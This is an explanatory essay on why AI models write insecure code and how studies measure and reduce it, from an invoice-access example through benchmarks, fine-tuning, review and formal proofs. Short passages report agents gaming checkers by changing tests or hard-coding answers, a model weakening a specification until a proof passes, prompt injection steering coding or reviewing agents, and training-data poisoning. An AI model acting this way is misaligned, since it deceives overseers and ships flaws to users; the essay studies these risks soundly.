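The second line redirects visitors who haven't logged in to the login page, the placeholder prevents SQL injection, and a number that matches no invoice produces a "not found" page. The developer runs three tests, and all of them pass. A customer called Ana logs in and sees her own invoice, number 1041. She asks for an invoice that doesn't exist and gets "not found". A visitor who hasn't logged in lands on the login page.

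Then Ana changes 1041 to 1042 in the address bar and reads Ben's invoice. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026), which describes a tool for finding such flaws, gives the general rule: before an access takes effect, the code must establish that this caller may perform this operation on this object. The page establishes that Ana is a customer but never compares her with the invoice's owner. The missing ownership check is one more condition in the database command:

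```python
"SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = ? AND customer_id = ?",
(number, current_user.id)
```

Ana now gets "not found" for invoice 1042. A fourth test, in which Ana asks for Ben's invoice, would have exposed the flaw, but someone would have had to think of writing it. The repair also doesn't suit every shop, because it stops the shop's accountant, who owns no invoices, from opening any.

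Engineers call this type of flaw broken access control. Since 2021, it has topped the list of web application risks kept by OWASP, a non-profit security group. In November 2025, according to *ABSENTIA* (2026), one such flaw exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 papers submitted to ICLR, an AI conference.

AI assistants make much the same mistake in practice. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which developers coded with an assistant. In one, the model wrote a profile-update page that took the user's ID from the visitor's request, so anyone could edit any profile by sending a different ID. The developer noticed at once. Only one other developer caught a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned, by asking the assistant whether there were any more.

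### Where the flaws come from

A model learns to program by predicting existing code, so it picks up what programmers usually write. *TOSSS* (2026) points out that public repositories still hold old versions of files whose flaws developers have since fixed. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a research review, cites an audit that found 19,944 such files in training data.

A common line in the C language shows how a habit becomes a flaw:

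```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

AI models can introduce a security flaw when they write C code that reserves memory for n 4-byte integers without checking whether the total size is too large. If the program calculates that size in 32 bits and n is 1,073,741,825, the result should be 2^32 + 4, but 32 bits can only hold values up to 2^32 − 1, so it wraps around to 4. The program reserves 4 bytes and then writes far beyond them. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave seven models 500 requests for security-sensitive code, and all seven produced this flaw. Blain and Noiseux suggest that the models learned it from C code on the internet, which overwhelmingly lacks the check that would prevent the overflow.

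Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and each model made broadly the same errors. Shared training data would explain this, but so would C itself, which makes some errors easy for anyone to make.

*Taught by the Flawed* (Xia and Alalfi, 2025) tested the explanation by training a small model twice, once on 113,811 Python functions and once without the 6% of them that a scanner had flagged. Asked for code to look up a user in a database, the first version pasted the username into the command and the second used a placeholder. This fits the explanation, but neither answer worked as written, and most of the answers to the other four requests were too garbled to judge. A single bad example in the prompt seems to matter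 less than the training data, since *SoK* (2025) found that models shown vulnerable code reproduced the flaw no more often than models shown the patched version.

Another cause is that requests rarely mention security. The shop's developer asked only for a page that shows an invoice. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 programming tasks that also don't mention security, and uses hidden tests to attack the code that models write for them. The best model's code both worked and withstood the attacks in only about a quarter of the tasks.

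Models often have security knowledge that they don't use, which *SPLASH* (2026) describes as inactive while a capable model writes code. *SecReason* (2026) found that models draft the code early in the reasoning they produce before answering. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the reasoning before secure answers mentioned security at least as often as the reasoning before insecure ones, by a margin of up to 29 percentage points. This is a correlation, and easier tasks might explain both the mentions and the secure answers.

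Reminding a model about security doesn't give it missing information about who is allowed to do what. In Wu and colleagues' tests, models almost never avoided flaws that depended on an unstated policy. Sometimes the model could work out the policy from existing code. If twenty other pages in a shop's program filter by `customer_id`, the twenty-first probably should too. In a new program, there is no existing code to follow, so the model has to ask or guess.

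Training can also make insecure code more likely. After a model has learned from existing code, labs improve it with reinforcement learning. The model writes many programs, a checker scores them, and training makes programs like the high-scoring ones more common. If the score depends only on functional tests, both versions of the invoice page earn the same reward. If one of the tests opens Ben's invoice from Ana's account, the secure version earns less. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that agents learn to satisfy a checker in unintended ways, such as changing the tests or writing the expected answers into the code. Labs don't publish their full reward schemes, so the evidence that this training causes security flaws is indirect.

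Repairs can also introduce flaws. Suppose the shop's accountant complains that invoices no longer open. The quickest repair is to delete `AND customer_id = ?`. This satisfies the accountant and passes every functional test, but it removes a safeguard whose purpose nobody wrote down. Studies of repair have mostly measured new mistakes rather than lost safeguards. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reports that models added input filters that an attacker could force to run extremely slowly, and logging code that let attackers forge entries.

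AI models can also introduce flaws through the software packages they recommend. A model may recommend a version that had no known vulnerabilities when its training data ended but has since received a CVE number. It may also invent a plausible package name, which an attacker can register and use to distribute malicious code. These flaws are among the easier ones to control because a tool can check names and versions against public lists before installation. However, checking that a package exists won't catch a malicious one that has already been published.

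Finally, a coding agent receives both its instructions and the files it reads as text, so an attacker who can add text to a file may be able to steer the agent towards insecure code. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should replace human inspection, concedes that the same trick could make a reviewing agent approve a harmful change. Attackers can also tamper with a model's training data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes research in which a handful of crafted files in that data made a model suggest insecure code.

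### Instructions, fine-tuning and rewards

When a request doesn't mention security, the simplest remedy is to ask for secure code. Blain and Noiseux reran 50 of their requests on five models, adding an instruction to follow security best practices and guard against integer overflow. The share of programs with a flaw fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and memory errors hardly changed.

Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues got better results from prompts, and better still from fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a small set of examples). They gave five models ten unfinished pieces of web code in each of four languages, asked for ten completions each time, and analysed 9,600 samples, mostly with the scanner CodeQL. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best, averaged over languages.

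| Remedy | Fall in total severity of weaknesses | Fall in samples with a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the model insecure code to avoid | 9–34% | 4–23% |
| Listing general security rules | 40–50% | 28–43% |
| Having the model write its own security prompt | 53–69% | 40–54% |
| Fine-tuning on secure examples | 76–83% | 63–68% |

The programming languages probably explain part of the gap between the two studies. Many of Blain and Noiseux's requests required memory management in C, while Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues used Python, JavaScript, Java and Go, where many web flaws have well-known fixes. Fine-tuning removed SQL injection completely but was much less effective against poor checking of user input.

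Fine-tuning also leaves more weaknesses than the percentage reductions suggest. Before fine-tuning, 87% of GPT-4.1's Java samples had a weakness. Fine-tuning cut that share by 39%, to about 53%. Averaged over the four languages, about 28% of the fine-tuned model's samples had a weakness. The training examples, 54 per language, covered the same ten scenarios as the test, so the results don't show how the models would handle unfamiliar tasks. GPT-5, the newest model in the study, could not be fine-tuned.

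Security prompts sometimes broke the program. The share of functional tests that GPT-5's JavaScript passed fell from 97% to 77% after the prompt that showed insecure code. More detailed advice did not always help. In a smaller trial, naming the exact safe function to use cut severity by 70–73% in Python, but results in Java ranged from 37% better to 12% worse. The most useful instruction for the invoice page would be a policy, such as "only the invoice's owner and accounting staff may open it". This gives the model a fact it lacks, whereas general advice only repeats rules it may already have learned.

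Changing the training reward targets the incentive to write code that merely works. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, used the formula

R = αR_func + βR_sec

where R_func scores whether the program works, R_sec scores its security, and α and β set their relative weight. With β at zero, the two invoice pages tie. With β above zero, the secure page wins, provided that R_sec can detect the missing check. Sijwali and Saha's scanner found no flaws at all in their small evaluation, so the experiment can't show how much the security term helped.

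A model rewarded only for security could score well by writing an empty program, which contains no vulnerabilities. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) prevents this by comparing each new program with what the model wrote before this training. It penalises large deletions and gives high rewards for security only to programs that keep the original structure. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) uses a second model to mark the secure passages in a program and rewards those passages specifically. Both methods train the model to meet another model's standard of security, including any mistakes in it.

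### A second pass over the code

Another approach is to repair flaws right after the first draft is written. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, tested this on four Claude models with 26 requests and ten runs of each setup. One session wrote the code, and another session of the same model reviewed it. The first session then received the review findings, along with descriptions of real attacks, and tried to fix the flaws. The average number of scanner findings per program fell from 1.34 to 0.78, or 42%. It fell 57% when the first session also received findings from two static analysis tools, which check code without running it.

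The same two tools then counted the remaining flaws, so some of the extra improvement may only show that the model writing the code had adapted it to those tools' checks. Surikov didn't test whether the repaired programs still worked. Between 15% and 22% of repairs introduced at least one new type of finding. Code from Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the cleanest first drafts, improved least, by 9% in the first setup and 29% in the second. A repair step may therefore help less as first drafts get better.

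### Why the reviewer may miss what the writer missed

If a model writes a flaw because it never learned the relevant rule, another session of the same model hasn't learned it either. Suppose a model writes 100 flaws, 60 because it overlooked a rule it knows and 40 because it lacks the rule or the facts. A fresh session catches 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, or 58 in all. At the same rates, a second review catches only 9 of the remaining 42, because 36 of them come from the second group. Assuming that every review catches 58% of flaws would give an estimate of about 24.

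*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how much AI reviewers' findings overlap. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors, and several models reviewed them. Two separate Claude sessions shared 52% of their combined findings, and two GPT-5.4 sessions shared 59%. The overlap was 46% between Claude and GPT-5.4, and 37% between Claude and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

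In the main comparison, one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two Claude reviews found 64. This supports using a second company's model, but GPT-5.4 may have just been the better reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. On the code alone, Claude scored slightly better than GPT-5.4, even though Claude had written the code. Most of the errors had nothing to do with security. Claude also inserted the errors deliberately, so Song measured the overlap between reviewers, not how often a reviewer misses the same mistakes as the writer.

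*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) provides better evidence about mistakes that models make unprompted. The researchers had coding agents from several companies write the same program, which decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and ran 48 versions on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The original experiment in 1986 found the same pattern in 27 versions written by people.

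Even so, when Ron and colleagues took a majority vote among three versions, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. But a vote would not protect the invoice page if all three versions left out the ownership check, because all three would agree on the wrong result.

Self-review can catch flaws that a model introduced, because finding a flaw is a different task from avoiding one. The writer has to choose a design, make the program run and satisfy the request, while the reviewer has finished code and one question to answer. In a test by Blain and Noiseux, five models reviewed 89 of their own programs with proven flaws and identified 70 as vulnerable. The test included only flawed programs, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%, as one of the five did. Still, the result is evidence against the idea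 that a reviewer always misses the same flaws as the writer. A different model, or a different kind of check, is most useful for the 19 programs whose flaws were missed.

Having a model review code can also introduce bugs. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers that could rewrite solutions to 116 programming problems but couldn't run them. The share of GPT-5.5's solutions that passed rose from 71.6% to 84.5% when GPT-5.5 reviewed them, and to 89.7% when Claude Opus 4.7 did. Claude's review of its own solutions fixed three and broke three, while GPT-5.5's review of Claude's solutions fixed three and broke thirteen. These were ordinary bugs, but to avoid security flaws too, a team could reasonably have the reviewer report problems rather than rewrite the code, and rerun every test after a repair.

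### Scanners, fuzzers and safer languages

Static analysis doesn't rely on a model to find flaws, so it can catch ones that both writer and reviewer miss. It works well when it can trace data through the program, as in SQL injection, where a visitor's text ends up in a database command. The flawed invoice page handles the invoice number safely. Its flaw involves the relationship between Ana and invoice 1042, which appears nowhere in the code, so the tool has no path to trace.

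*ABSENTIA* tested two popular tools, CodeQL and Semgrep, on 30 real access-control flaws, and neither found any. Its own tool, which infers from the rest of the application what each page should guarantee, found 19, though only about half of its reports were correct. The fine-tuning and repair studies both used CodeQL for much of their counting, so they would have missed most cases where an ownership check was absent.

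Blain and Noiseux found that six standard tools caught only 2 of 90 flaws that the pair had proved with a mathematical solver, most of them integer overflows. This result calls for some caution because the two founded Cobalt AI, the company behind the checker they used, and because they assumed 32-bit arithmetic for memory sizes. Most laptops and servers use 64 bits, and the `malloc` line above would not overflow there with the same n, so some of the 88 missed flaws may be harmless on those machines.

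Fuzzing, by contrast, runs the program on huge numbers of random or unusual inputs and checks for crashes. It works well for finding memory errors, though the old FFmpeg flaw shows that automated testing can miss even those. A page that shows Ana the wrong invoice doesn't crash, so a fuzzer will catch the error only if someone has set it to check that Ana never sees Ben's name.

A language or framework can prevent some mistakes, whatever their cause. Memory-safe languages prevent the buffer overflow in the C example, and Google has relied on this in moving Android towards Rust. These languages don't prevent other flaws. In Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues' tests, Go code had fewer weaknesses than code in the other three languages, but between 40% and 59% of the original Go samples still had at least one. The most common weakness let a visitor reach files outside the intended folder.

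Blain and Noiseux came across a safeguard of this kind by accident. One program had a flaw that would have let a crafted archive write files where it shouldn't, but Python 3.12 blocked it. Some databases can protect invoices in a similar way. The owner has to write a rule that customers may read only their own rows, with an exception for the accountant, but the database then applies that rule to every query, including those where the model left out the check.

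### What a proof guarantees

Formal verification goes further than any test. A programmer writes a specification in mathematical language, and a proof shows that the program satisfies it for every possible input. For the invoice page, part of the specification might be:

For every user u and number n, if show_invoice(u, n) returns invoice i, then owner(i) = u.

A proof covers every combination of user and invoice, including users who haven't signed up yet, while a tester could try a thousand. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step. This suits AI well because nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that if the model makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again.

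A proof shows only that the code meets its specification. A page that always answers "not found" satisfies the rule above, so the specification must also say that owners can see their invoices. If the shop leaves the accountant out of the specification, the proof will still succeed and the accountant will be locked out. A model with permission to edit the specification could weaken it until a proof succeeds, which is one reason *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* recommends reviewing specifications carefully and fuzzing them.

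The proof also holds only if everything the program relies on works correctly. Unless someone has verified those parts too, it assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly, the database returns the right rows and the processor works as documented. The rule also doesn't cover timing, so Ana might still learn whether an invoice exists from how long the page takes to respond.

Verified software runs in cryptography, operating-system kernels and compilers, but until recently verification was rare because it was expensive to have experts write the proofs by hand. Models now do much of the proof-writing. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) gave whole proof tasks to Claude Code, a general programming agent, and found that it could replace specialised proof systems with better results. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) describes a system that verified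 128 of 129 functions in a set of Rust modules. It also reports a harder test in which the best combination of model and agent solved over 80% of 849 tasks. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) used Claude Code and human review to produce machine-checked proofs for more than thirty published algorithms.

*RAIN* (2026), a specialised proof-writing agent, proved over 90% of the statements it attempted in a project published after the models it used, so the models could not have memorised the answers. On another set of proofs, it cost 49% less than Claude Code running a DeepSeek model and 17% less than OpenAI's Codex. Neither figure compares its cost with that of a proof written by an expert.

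*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) distinguishes between producing proofs and trusting them. AI has made proofs easier to produce, but that alone doesn't make them easier to trust, which includes checking that they prove the right thing. This check is easiest for algorithms and data structures because textbooks already define the correct answer, but they don't define application-specific rules such as who may open an invoice at a particular shop.

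## What tests of AI-written code have found

Few programs come with a proof of security, so researchers estimate how often AI-written code has flaws by giving models programming tasks and checking the answers. The results vary widely, even for a single model. In two tests from autumn 2026, 25%, 42% or 91% of attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced working code without the flaws the testers were looking for, depending on the task and on what other code the model could see. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows what the model had to write and how the testers searched for flaws.

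### Veracode's 80 tasks

The most widely reported figures come from Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools. Its test has 80 unfinished functions, 20 each in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python. A comment in each function describes what the missing lines should do, without mentioning security. The model fills in the lines, and Veracode's static analysis tool checks the result. The security pass rate is the share of answers in which the tool finds no vulnerability of the kind tested.

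In its first report, in July 2025, Veracode (2025) found flaws in 45% of cases, a pass rate of 55%. The average pass rate was still 55% in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) and 56% in that summer's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), in which GPT-5.5 came first with 68%. On 29 October 2026, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain since the series began, to an average of 62%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first with 73%.

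A more flattering figure, that the best model's answers are flawed only 28% of the time, comes from the same series. In November 2025, Veracode (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini had passed 72% of the tasks and GPT-5 had passed 70%. The 28% is GPT-5 Mini's failure rate, whereas the 45% from July is an average over all the models. The top score fell to 68% in summer 2026 because Veracode ranked 11 newer models, which did not include GPT-5 Mini. When Veracode called October's 73% a record, it gave the previous high as 68%, although GPT-5 Mini had already scored 72%.

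With 80 tasks, each answer is worth 1.25 points, so if Veracode kept the same number of tasks, the top score in October 2026 was only about one answer better than the top score a year earlier. Anthropic's models improved more. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62% in the summer, according to eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*, so Claude Opus 5.5 gained 11 points, or about nine answers, in a few months.

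The type of flaw matters far more than the choice of model. In the summer report, the pass rate was 87% for weak cryptography and 83% for SQL injection, but only 15% for cross-site scripting and 12% for log injection, in which an attacker adds false entries to a program's records. Take a line that records failed logins:

```python
log.warning("Failed login for " + name)
```

If a program writes a visitor's `name` to its log unchanged, the visitor can add a false entry by entering a name that contains a line break followed by "Successful login for admin". Removing line breaks from the name prevents this. Whether the code needs this fix depends on where `name` comes from, and a model given only one function can't check whether earlier code has already removed the line breaks.

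Vonk noticed that the October results seem inconsistent. The pass rates for the four flaw types (87.4%, 83.7%, 18% and 12.6%) average about 50%, well below the headline figure of 62%. This is probably because the headline figure covers only the 18 models in the October ranking, while the breakdown covers every model Veracode has tested. The summer results fit this explanation. The scores of the 11 ranked models average 56%, the same as the summer headline figure, while the graphs by flaw type include models from as far back as 2023.

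A rough calculation supports this explanation. Suppose the October breakdown combines the 18 models with about 150 older ones. To move the overall figures as much as they did, the 18 must have averaged about 40% on cross-site scripting, 14% on log injection and 93% on each of the other two types. Those four numbers average 60%, which is close to the headline figure.

If this is right, new models have improved on cross-site scripting by much more than the three points shown in the breakdown. In the summer, Veracode had blamed the poor results for cross-site scripting and log injection on "an architectural limitation" that more training data would not solve. That now looks too pessimistic for cross-site scripting, but it may still be right for log injection, since even the new models would be failing about six times out of seven.

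Veracode has a commercial interest in these results. Vonk reports that the company's October post argues that a mid-priced model combined with Veracode's scanner beats a top model whose code nobody checks. This is no reason to dismiss the scores, but an outsider would need Veracode's product to repeat the test exactly.

### Seven models and 500 prompts

Blain and Noiseux found a similar average in April 2026 by a different method. They gave seven models the same 500 prompts, 100 in each of five areas, and judged 55.8% of the resulting 3,500 programs vulnerable. GPT-4o did worst, with flaws in 62.4% of its programs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 48.4%. The other five models were GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout.

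These were not the strongest models of the time. Blain and Noiseux chose them partly for their low cost and left out others such as Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They expected the same patterns in stronger models but did not test this. The 55.8% figure is therefore poor evidence about the best models of April 2026, and even poorer evidence about those of December.

For 1,055 of the flaws, the mathematical solver found a specific input that triggers the error. The rest are less well established because they only match a suspicious pattern. Blain and Noiseux also picked seven flaws to try to exploit, and succeeded with six.

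Even the solver's evidence of a bug doesn't show that an attacker can exploit it. One prompt asked for a C function that reads n integers from a file and returns them as an array. The solver can show that some value of n causes an overflow in that function, but not that an attacker can choose n. In a complete program, the code that calls the function may already reject large values.

The average also depends on the mix of prompts. Models wrote flawed code in 87% of answers about integer arithmetic and 67% of answers about reserving memory, compared with 56% for handling input, 44% for passwords and logins, and 25% for cryptography. Without the integer and memory prompts, the average would be 42%. A company that writes websites in Python would therefore learn little from the 55.8% average, and a company that writes C for small devices might find it too low.

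### Attacks on working programs

A more direct test is to run the program and attack it. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) describes one such test, BaxBench. Testers give the model a specification for a web application's backend, the part that runs on the server. They run functional tests on the code it writes, then launch prepared attacks, such as SQL injection. The code counts as correct and secure only if it passes the functional tests and every attack fails.

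*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports new BaxBench runs with Claude Opus 4.5, each covering 28 applications. In one run, 17 of the 28 (61%) worked and withstood the attacks. With a reminder written by BaxBench's designers to match the attacks, 23 did (82%). An ordinary user could not write such a reminder without knowing the attacks in advance, so 82% is a best case. When an agent wrote the applications with Flask, the toolkit from the invoice example, the reminder reduced the number that worked and withstood the attacks from 18 to 15, because fewer of them worked at all.

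The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* is much harder. Wu and colleagues started from 150 real vulnerabilities in existing projects. They cut the flawed code out of each project in three ways, by removing a function, whole files or a large part of the program. They then asked agents to write the missing code from a description of what it should do. The removed code averaged 155 lines in the function tasks and 4,120 in the largest ones. They also checked that the repaired project passed their hidden tests and that the tests caught the flaw in the original.

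Six models each attempted all 450 tasks. Four of the models were tested again with one extra sentence asking for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Works and is secure | With the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 25.1% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |
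| Kimi K3 | 16.4% | not tested |

Most of the failures were programs that worked but were insecure, since five of the six models wrote working code in about 90% of the tasks. In one task, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a feature that imports settings from an uploaded YAML file. It wrote 207 lines of code and 33 checks of its own, fixed a bug they revealed, and passed all 14 functional tests. But it used a YAML reader that lets the uploaded file create arbitrary objects inside the program, which an attacker can exploit, and it failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe version of the same reader.

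The one-sentence reminder helped three of the models a great deal, whereas a similar instruction had barely helped the older models that Blain and Noiseux tested. But the reminder did little for flaws that depend on an unstated policy. In the main test, the six models wrote working code without the flaw in 34% of the memory-safety tasks, but in only 2.4% of tasks where the program had to refuse to contact certain addresses and 0.7% of those where it had to withhold certain data. With the reminder, the memory-safety rate rose to about 50% for the three models that benefited, while the other two categories remained among the lowest-scoring.

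More code didn't mean less security. Every model's share of working, secure answers was the same or higher when it rebuilt a large part of the program than when it filled in a function. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a gap invites the model to write the original, flawed version, while a model that designs the whole part can choose its own checks. (Several of them work for Alibaba, whose Qwen3.8-Max helped to write the tests and specifications. It came third, so there is no obvious sign that this gave it an advantage.)

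Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, measured how strongly the surrounding code affects the security of what agents write. They took five widely used C and C++ projects, removed passages where a programmer had once made a memory error, and asked agents to fill them in. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, which asked for the same passage but differed in the surrounding code. In one version, similar code elsewhere in the project was mostly secure, with safeguards such as checking that a value is within bounds. In the other, most of that code lacked these checks.

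GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the memory error in 91% of attempts when similar existing code was secure and in 42% when it was not. The gap was at least 25 percentage points for all five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and averaged 35 points. Warning the models not to carry over bugs from existing code narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The effect was much weaker when the agents did not need to read the other code. In a second experiment, three of the models wrote new web applications in a folder that already held unrelated ones. Compared with an empty folder, insecure existing applications lowered the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, while secure ones raised it by 4.4.

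A model could do far better in a lab's tests on clean, recent code than on a customer's project with decades of old C. Cleaning up old code should also make the model's new code safer, which is a reason to use AI to find latent flaws even if the goal is to prevent new ones.

Neither team tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which were among the strongest public models in December 2026. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out only in November, may do better than the models tested.

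### What each kind of test misses

Tests of single functions, like Veracode's, leave out the rest of the program. Many website toolkits automatically neutralise text before displaying it, so code that fails the cross-site scripting test might be harmless in a real application. But Sun and colleagues found that the rest of the program can also make a model's code worse. Scores for isolated functions could therefore overstate or understate the risk to a particular customer.

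Static analysis can raise false alarms. Veracode chose four types of flaw on which it considers its tool very accurate, but it also says the tool is not "path sensitive", meaning that it doesn't work out which branch of a program will run. Suppose a function stops if a visitor's name contains a line break, and otherwise writes the name to the log. This is safe, but a tool that ignores branches may detect only that the visitor's text reaches the log. Some of the answers that fail for log injection could be false alarms of this kind.

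Scanners also overlook errors of logic, such as the invoice page's missing ownership check, and none of the four types of bug Veracode tests for involves who is allowed to see which data. Veracode doesn't check whether the code works, so an answer that never queries the database would pass the test for SQL injection. Veracode's staff read a small sample of answers and found such cases extremely rare.

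An AI reviewer is more flexible than a scanner, but the number of issues it reports can depend on its instructions. For *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini to write three everyday scripts each, for jobs such as sending a batch of emails. They then told Claude Code to review the nine scripts and list no more than five issues in each. It listed exactly five for every script, so the total of 45 is a poor measure of how many flaws the scripts had. After they removed duplicates, 17 kinds of issue remained, including some that many engineers would not call vulnerabilities, such as unused code and a missing time limit on web requests.

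Testing programs by attacking them avoids most false alarms, because a successful attack is good evidence of a real flaw. But it finds only the flaws that the testers' attacks can expose. *AutoBaxBuilder* used AI agents to write new attacks for BaxBench's existing tasks, and these matched or outperformed the experts' attacks. Some programs that had passed earlier failed under the new attacks. Sun and colleagues tested each answer to their C and C++ tasks with a single attack aimed at one known error, and counted it as working if the project compiled. Even the 91% could therefore include programs that have other flaws or don't do their job.

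All of these tests use tasks that invite a flaw, so they can't show how often everyday code is insecure. Suppose that 5% of a company's code changes involve a choice like those in Veracode's tasks, and that its model gets 38% of those choices wrong, the average in October 2026. The model would then introduce such a flaw in 1.9% of changes. If only 1% of changes involve such a choice, the rate would be about 0.4%. The tests don't measure how many changes involve such a choice, and that share surely differs between a team that builds login systems and one that adjusts button colours. Wu and colleagues chose some of the hardest vulnerabilities they could find, so their results are not evidence that three-quarters of AI-written code is insecure.

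Public tests can also leak into training data. Veracode has kept its test the same since 2025 to compare models over time, but this also gives labs time to train on similar tasks, deliberately or not. A leak normally raises scores, but in security it can lower them. Experts on Wu's team read 120 failed attempts and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. Claude Fable 5 also lost some attempts because Anthropic's safety filter blocked them, so its 25% result understates what the model can do. New tasks are the best protection against leaks, and *AutoBaxBuilder* generated 40 new scenarios automatically.

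### Comparisons with human programmers

Veracode, Wu and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues tested only models, so these scores don't show whether models write less secure code than people do. There still seems to be no good comparison between people and current models.

Comparing a model's score with how human programmers did on the same tasks can be misleading. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) describes SusVibes, a test in which every task is a feature that a human programmer first wrote with a vulnerability and later repaired. The original programmers would score zero on their first attempts, because the test includes only features they got wrong. The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* also starts from known vulnerabilities.

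A model that scores 25% has avoided a quarter of those mistakes. This doesn't show that it is better than the programmers, who also wrote thousands of features without a known flaw. The model might have made mistakes in some of those features if it had written them. It may also have introduced new flaws that the hidden tests don't cover.

A fair comparison between a model and skilled programmers would be affordable, because the 150 function tasks in the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* require about 23,000 lines of code in total. If the programmers wrote working, secure code in 40% of the tasks and the model did so in 25%, a test of that size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The programmers would need the same task descriptions as the model, with no mention of security, and shouldn't know that the study is about security, since people who expect an attack write more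 carefully.

Blain and Noiseux cite a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues in which participants who used an AI assistant wrote significantly more vulnerabilities than those who worked without one, and were more confident in their code. They also cite a 2022 study by Pearce and colleagues, which found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the suggestions from an early version of GitHub Copilot. These studies are now mainly of historical interest, because the assistants of the time completed a few lines at a time and users had to put the pieces together. The 40% is close to Veracode's latest 38%, but the tasks and checkers differ too much to show that nothing has improved.

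### Whether the trend leads to zero

The plausibility of a promise about future models depends on how fast their code is getting safer. Veracode's series is the longest record available, and projections from it of when flaws would reach zero range from 2028 to the 2050s, depending on which trend one extends. The average share of flawed answers fell from 45% in July 2025 to 38% in October 2026, and a straight line through those two points would reach zero in about 2033. A line through only the last two editions, with 44% and 38%, would reach zero in 2028. The best model's share fell from 28% in October 2025 to 27% a year later, and at that pace would reach zero in the 2050s.

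None of these dates is a forecast, because the same series fits all three and so can't establish any one of them. The average depends heavily on which models Veracode includes, and the summer ranking had 11 models while the next had 18. It also covers models that a careful customer would never choose. The lowest-ranked models in October scored between 44% and 50%, so the average can rise as weak models catch up, even if the best model makes no fewer mistakes.

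The best model's record is more relevant to a lab's promise but harder to interpret. With 80 tasks, a difference of a few points could be due to chance. The attack-based tests are too new and too different from one another to show a trend, although Sun and colleagues note that newer generations of models produce fewer vulnerabilities in tests of this kind. The remaining flaws are also likely to be harder to remove. A model that already avoids SQL injection 93% of the time can gain only seven more points there, so the next improvements have to come from problems like log injection and unstated policies, where scores are still very low.

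Customers would benefit most from the third trend, the best model combined with review, but nobody has tracked it over several model generations. The available results suggest that review would help a lot but leave many flaws. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to look for bugs in their own vulnerable code, the agents found the vulnerability 70% of the time. With the security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working but vulnerable code in 41% of Wu and colleagues' tasks. If a review caught 70% of those flaws and every repair succeeded, about 12% of the tasks would still produce a working program with a known type of vulnerability.

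*SecProbe* (2026) tested how well agents find and repair vulnerabilities in 353 tasks, and no model fully succeeded in more than 30% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 25%. Many other attempts partly succeeded, and Kimi K3 averaged 76 points out of 100. Using more than one model would also help, since at least one of the six models in the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* succeeded in 44% of the tasks without a reminder, compared with 25% for the best single model. None of the six wrote a working, secure program for the other 56%, so even a perfect judge could not have found one among their answers.

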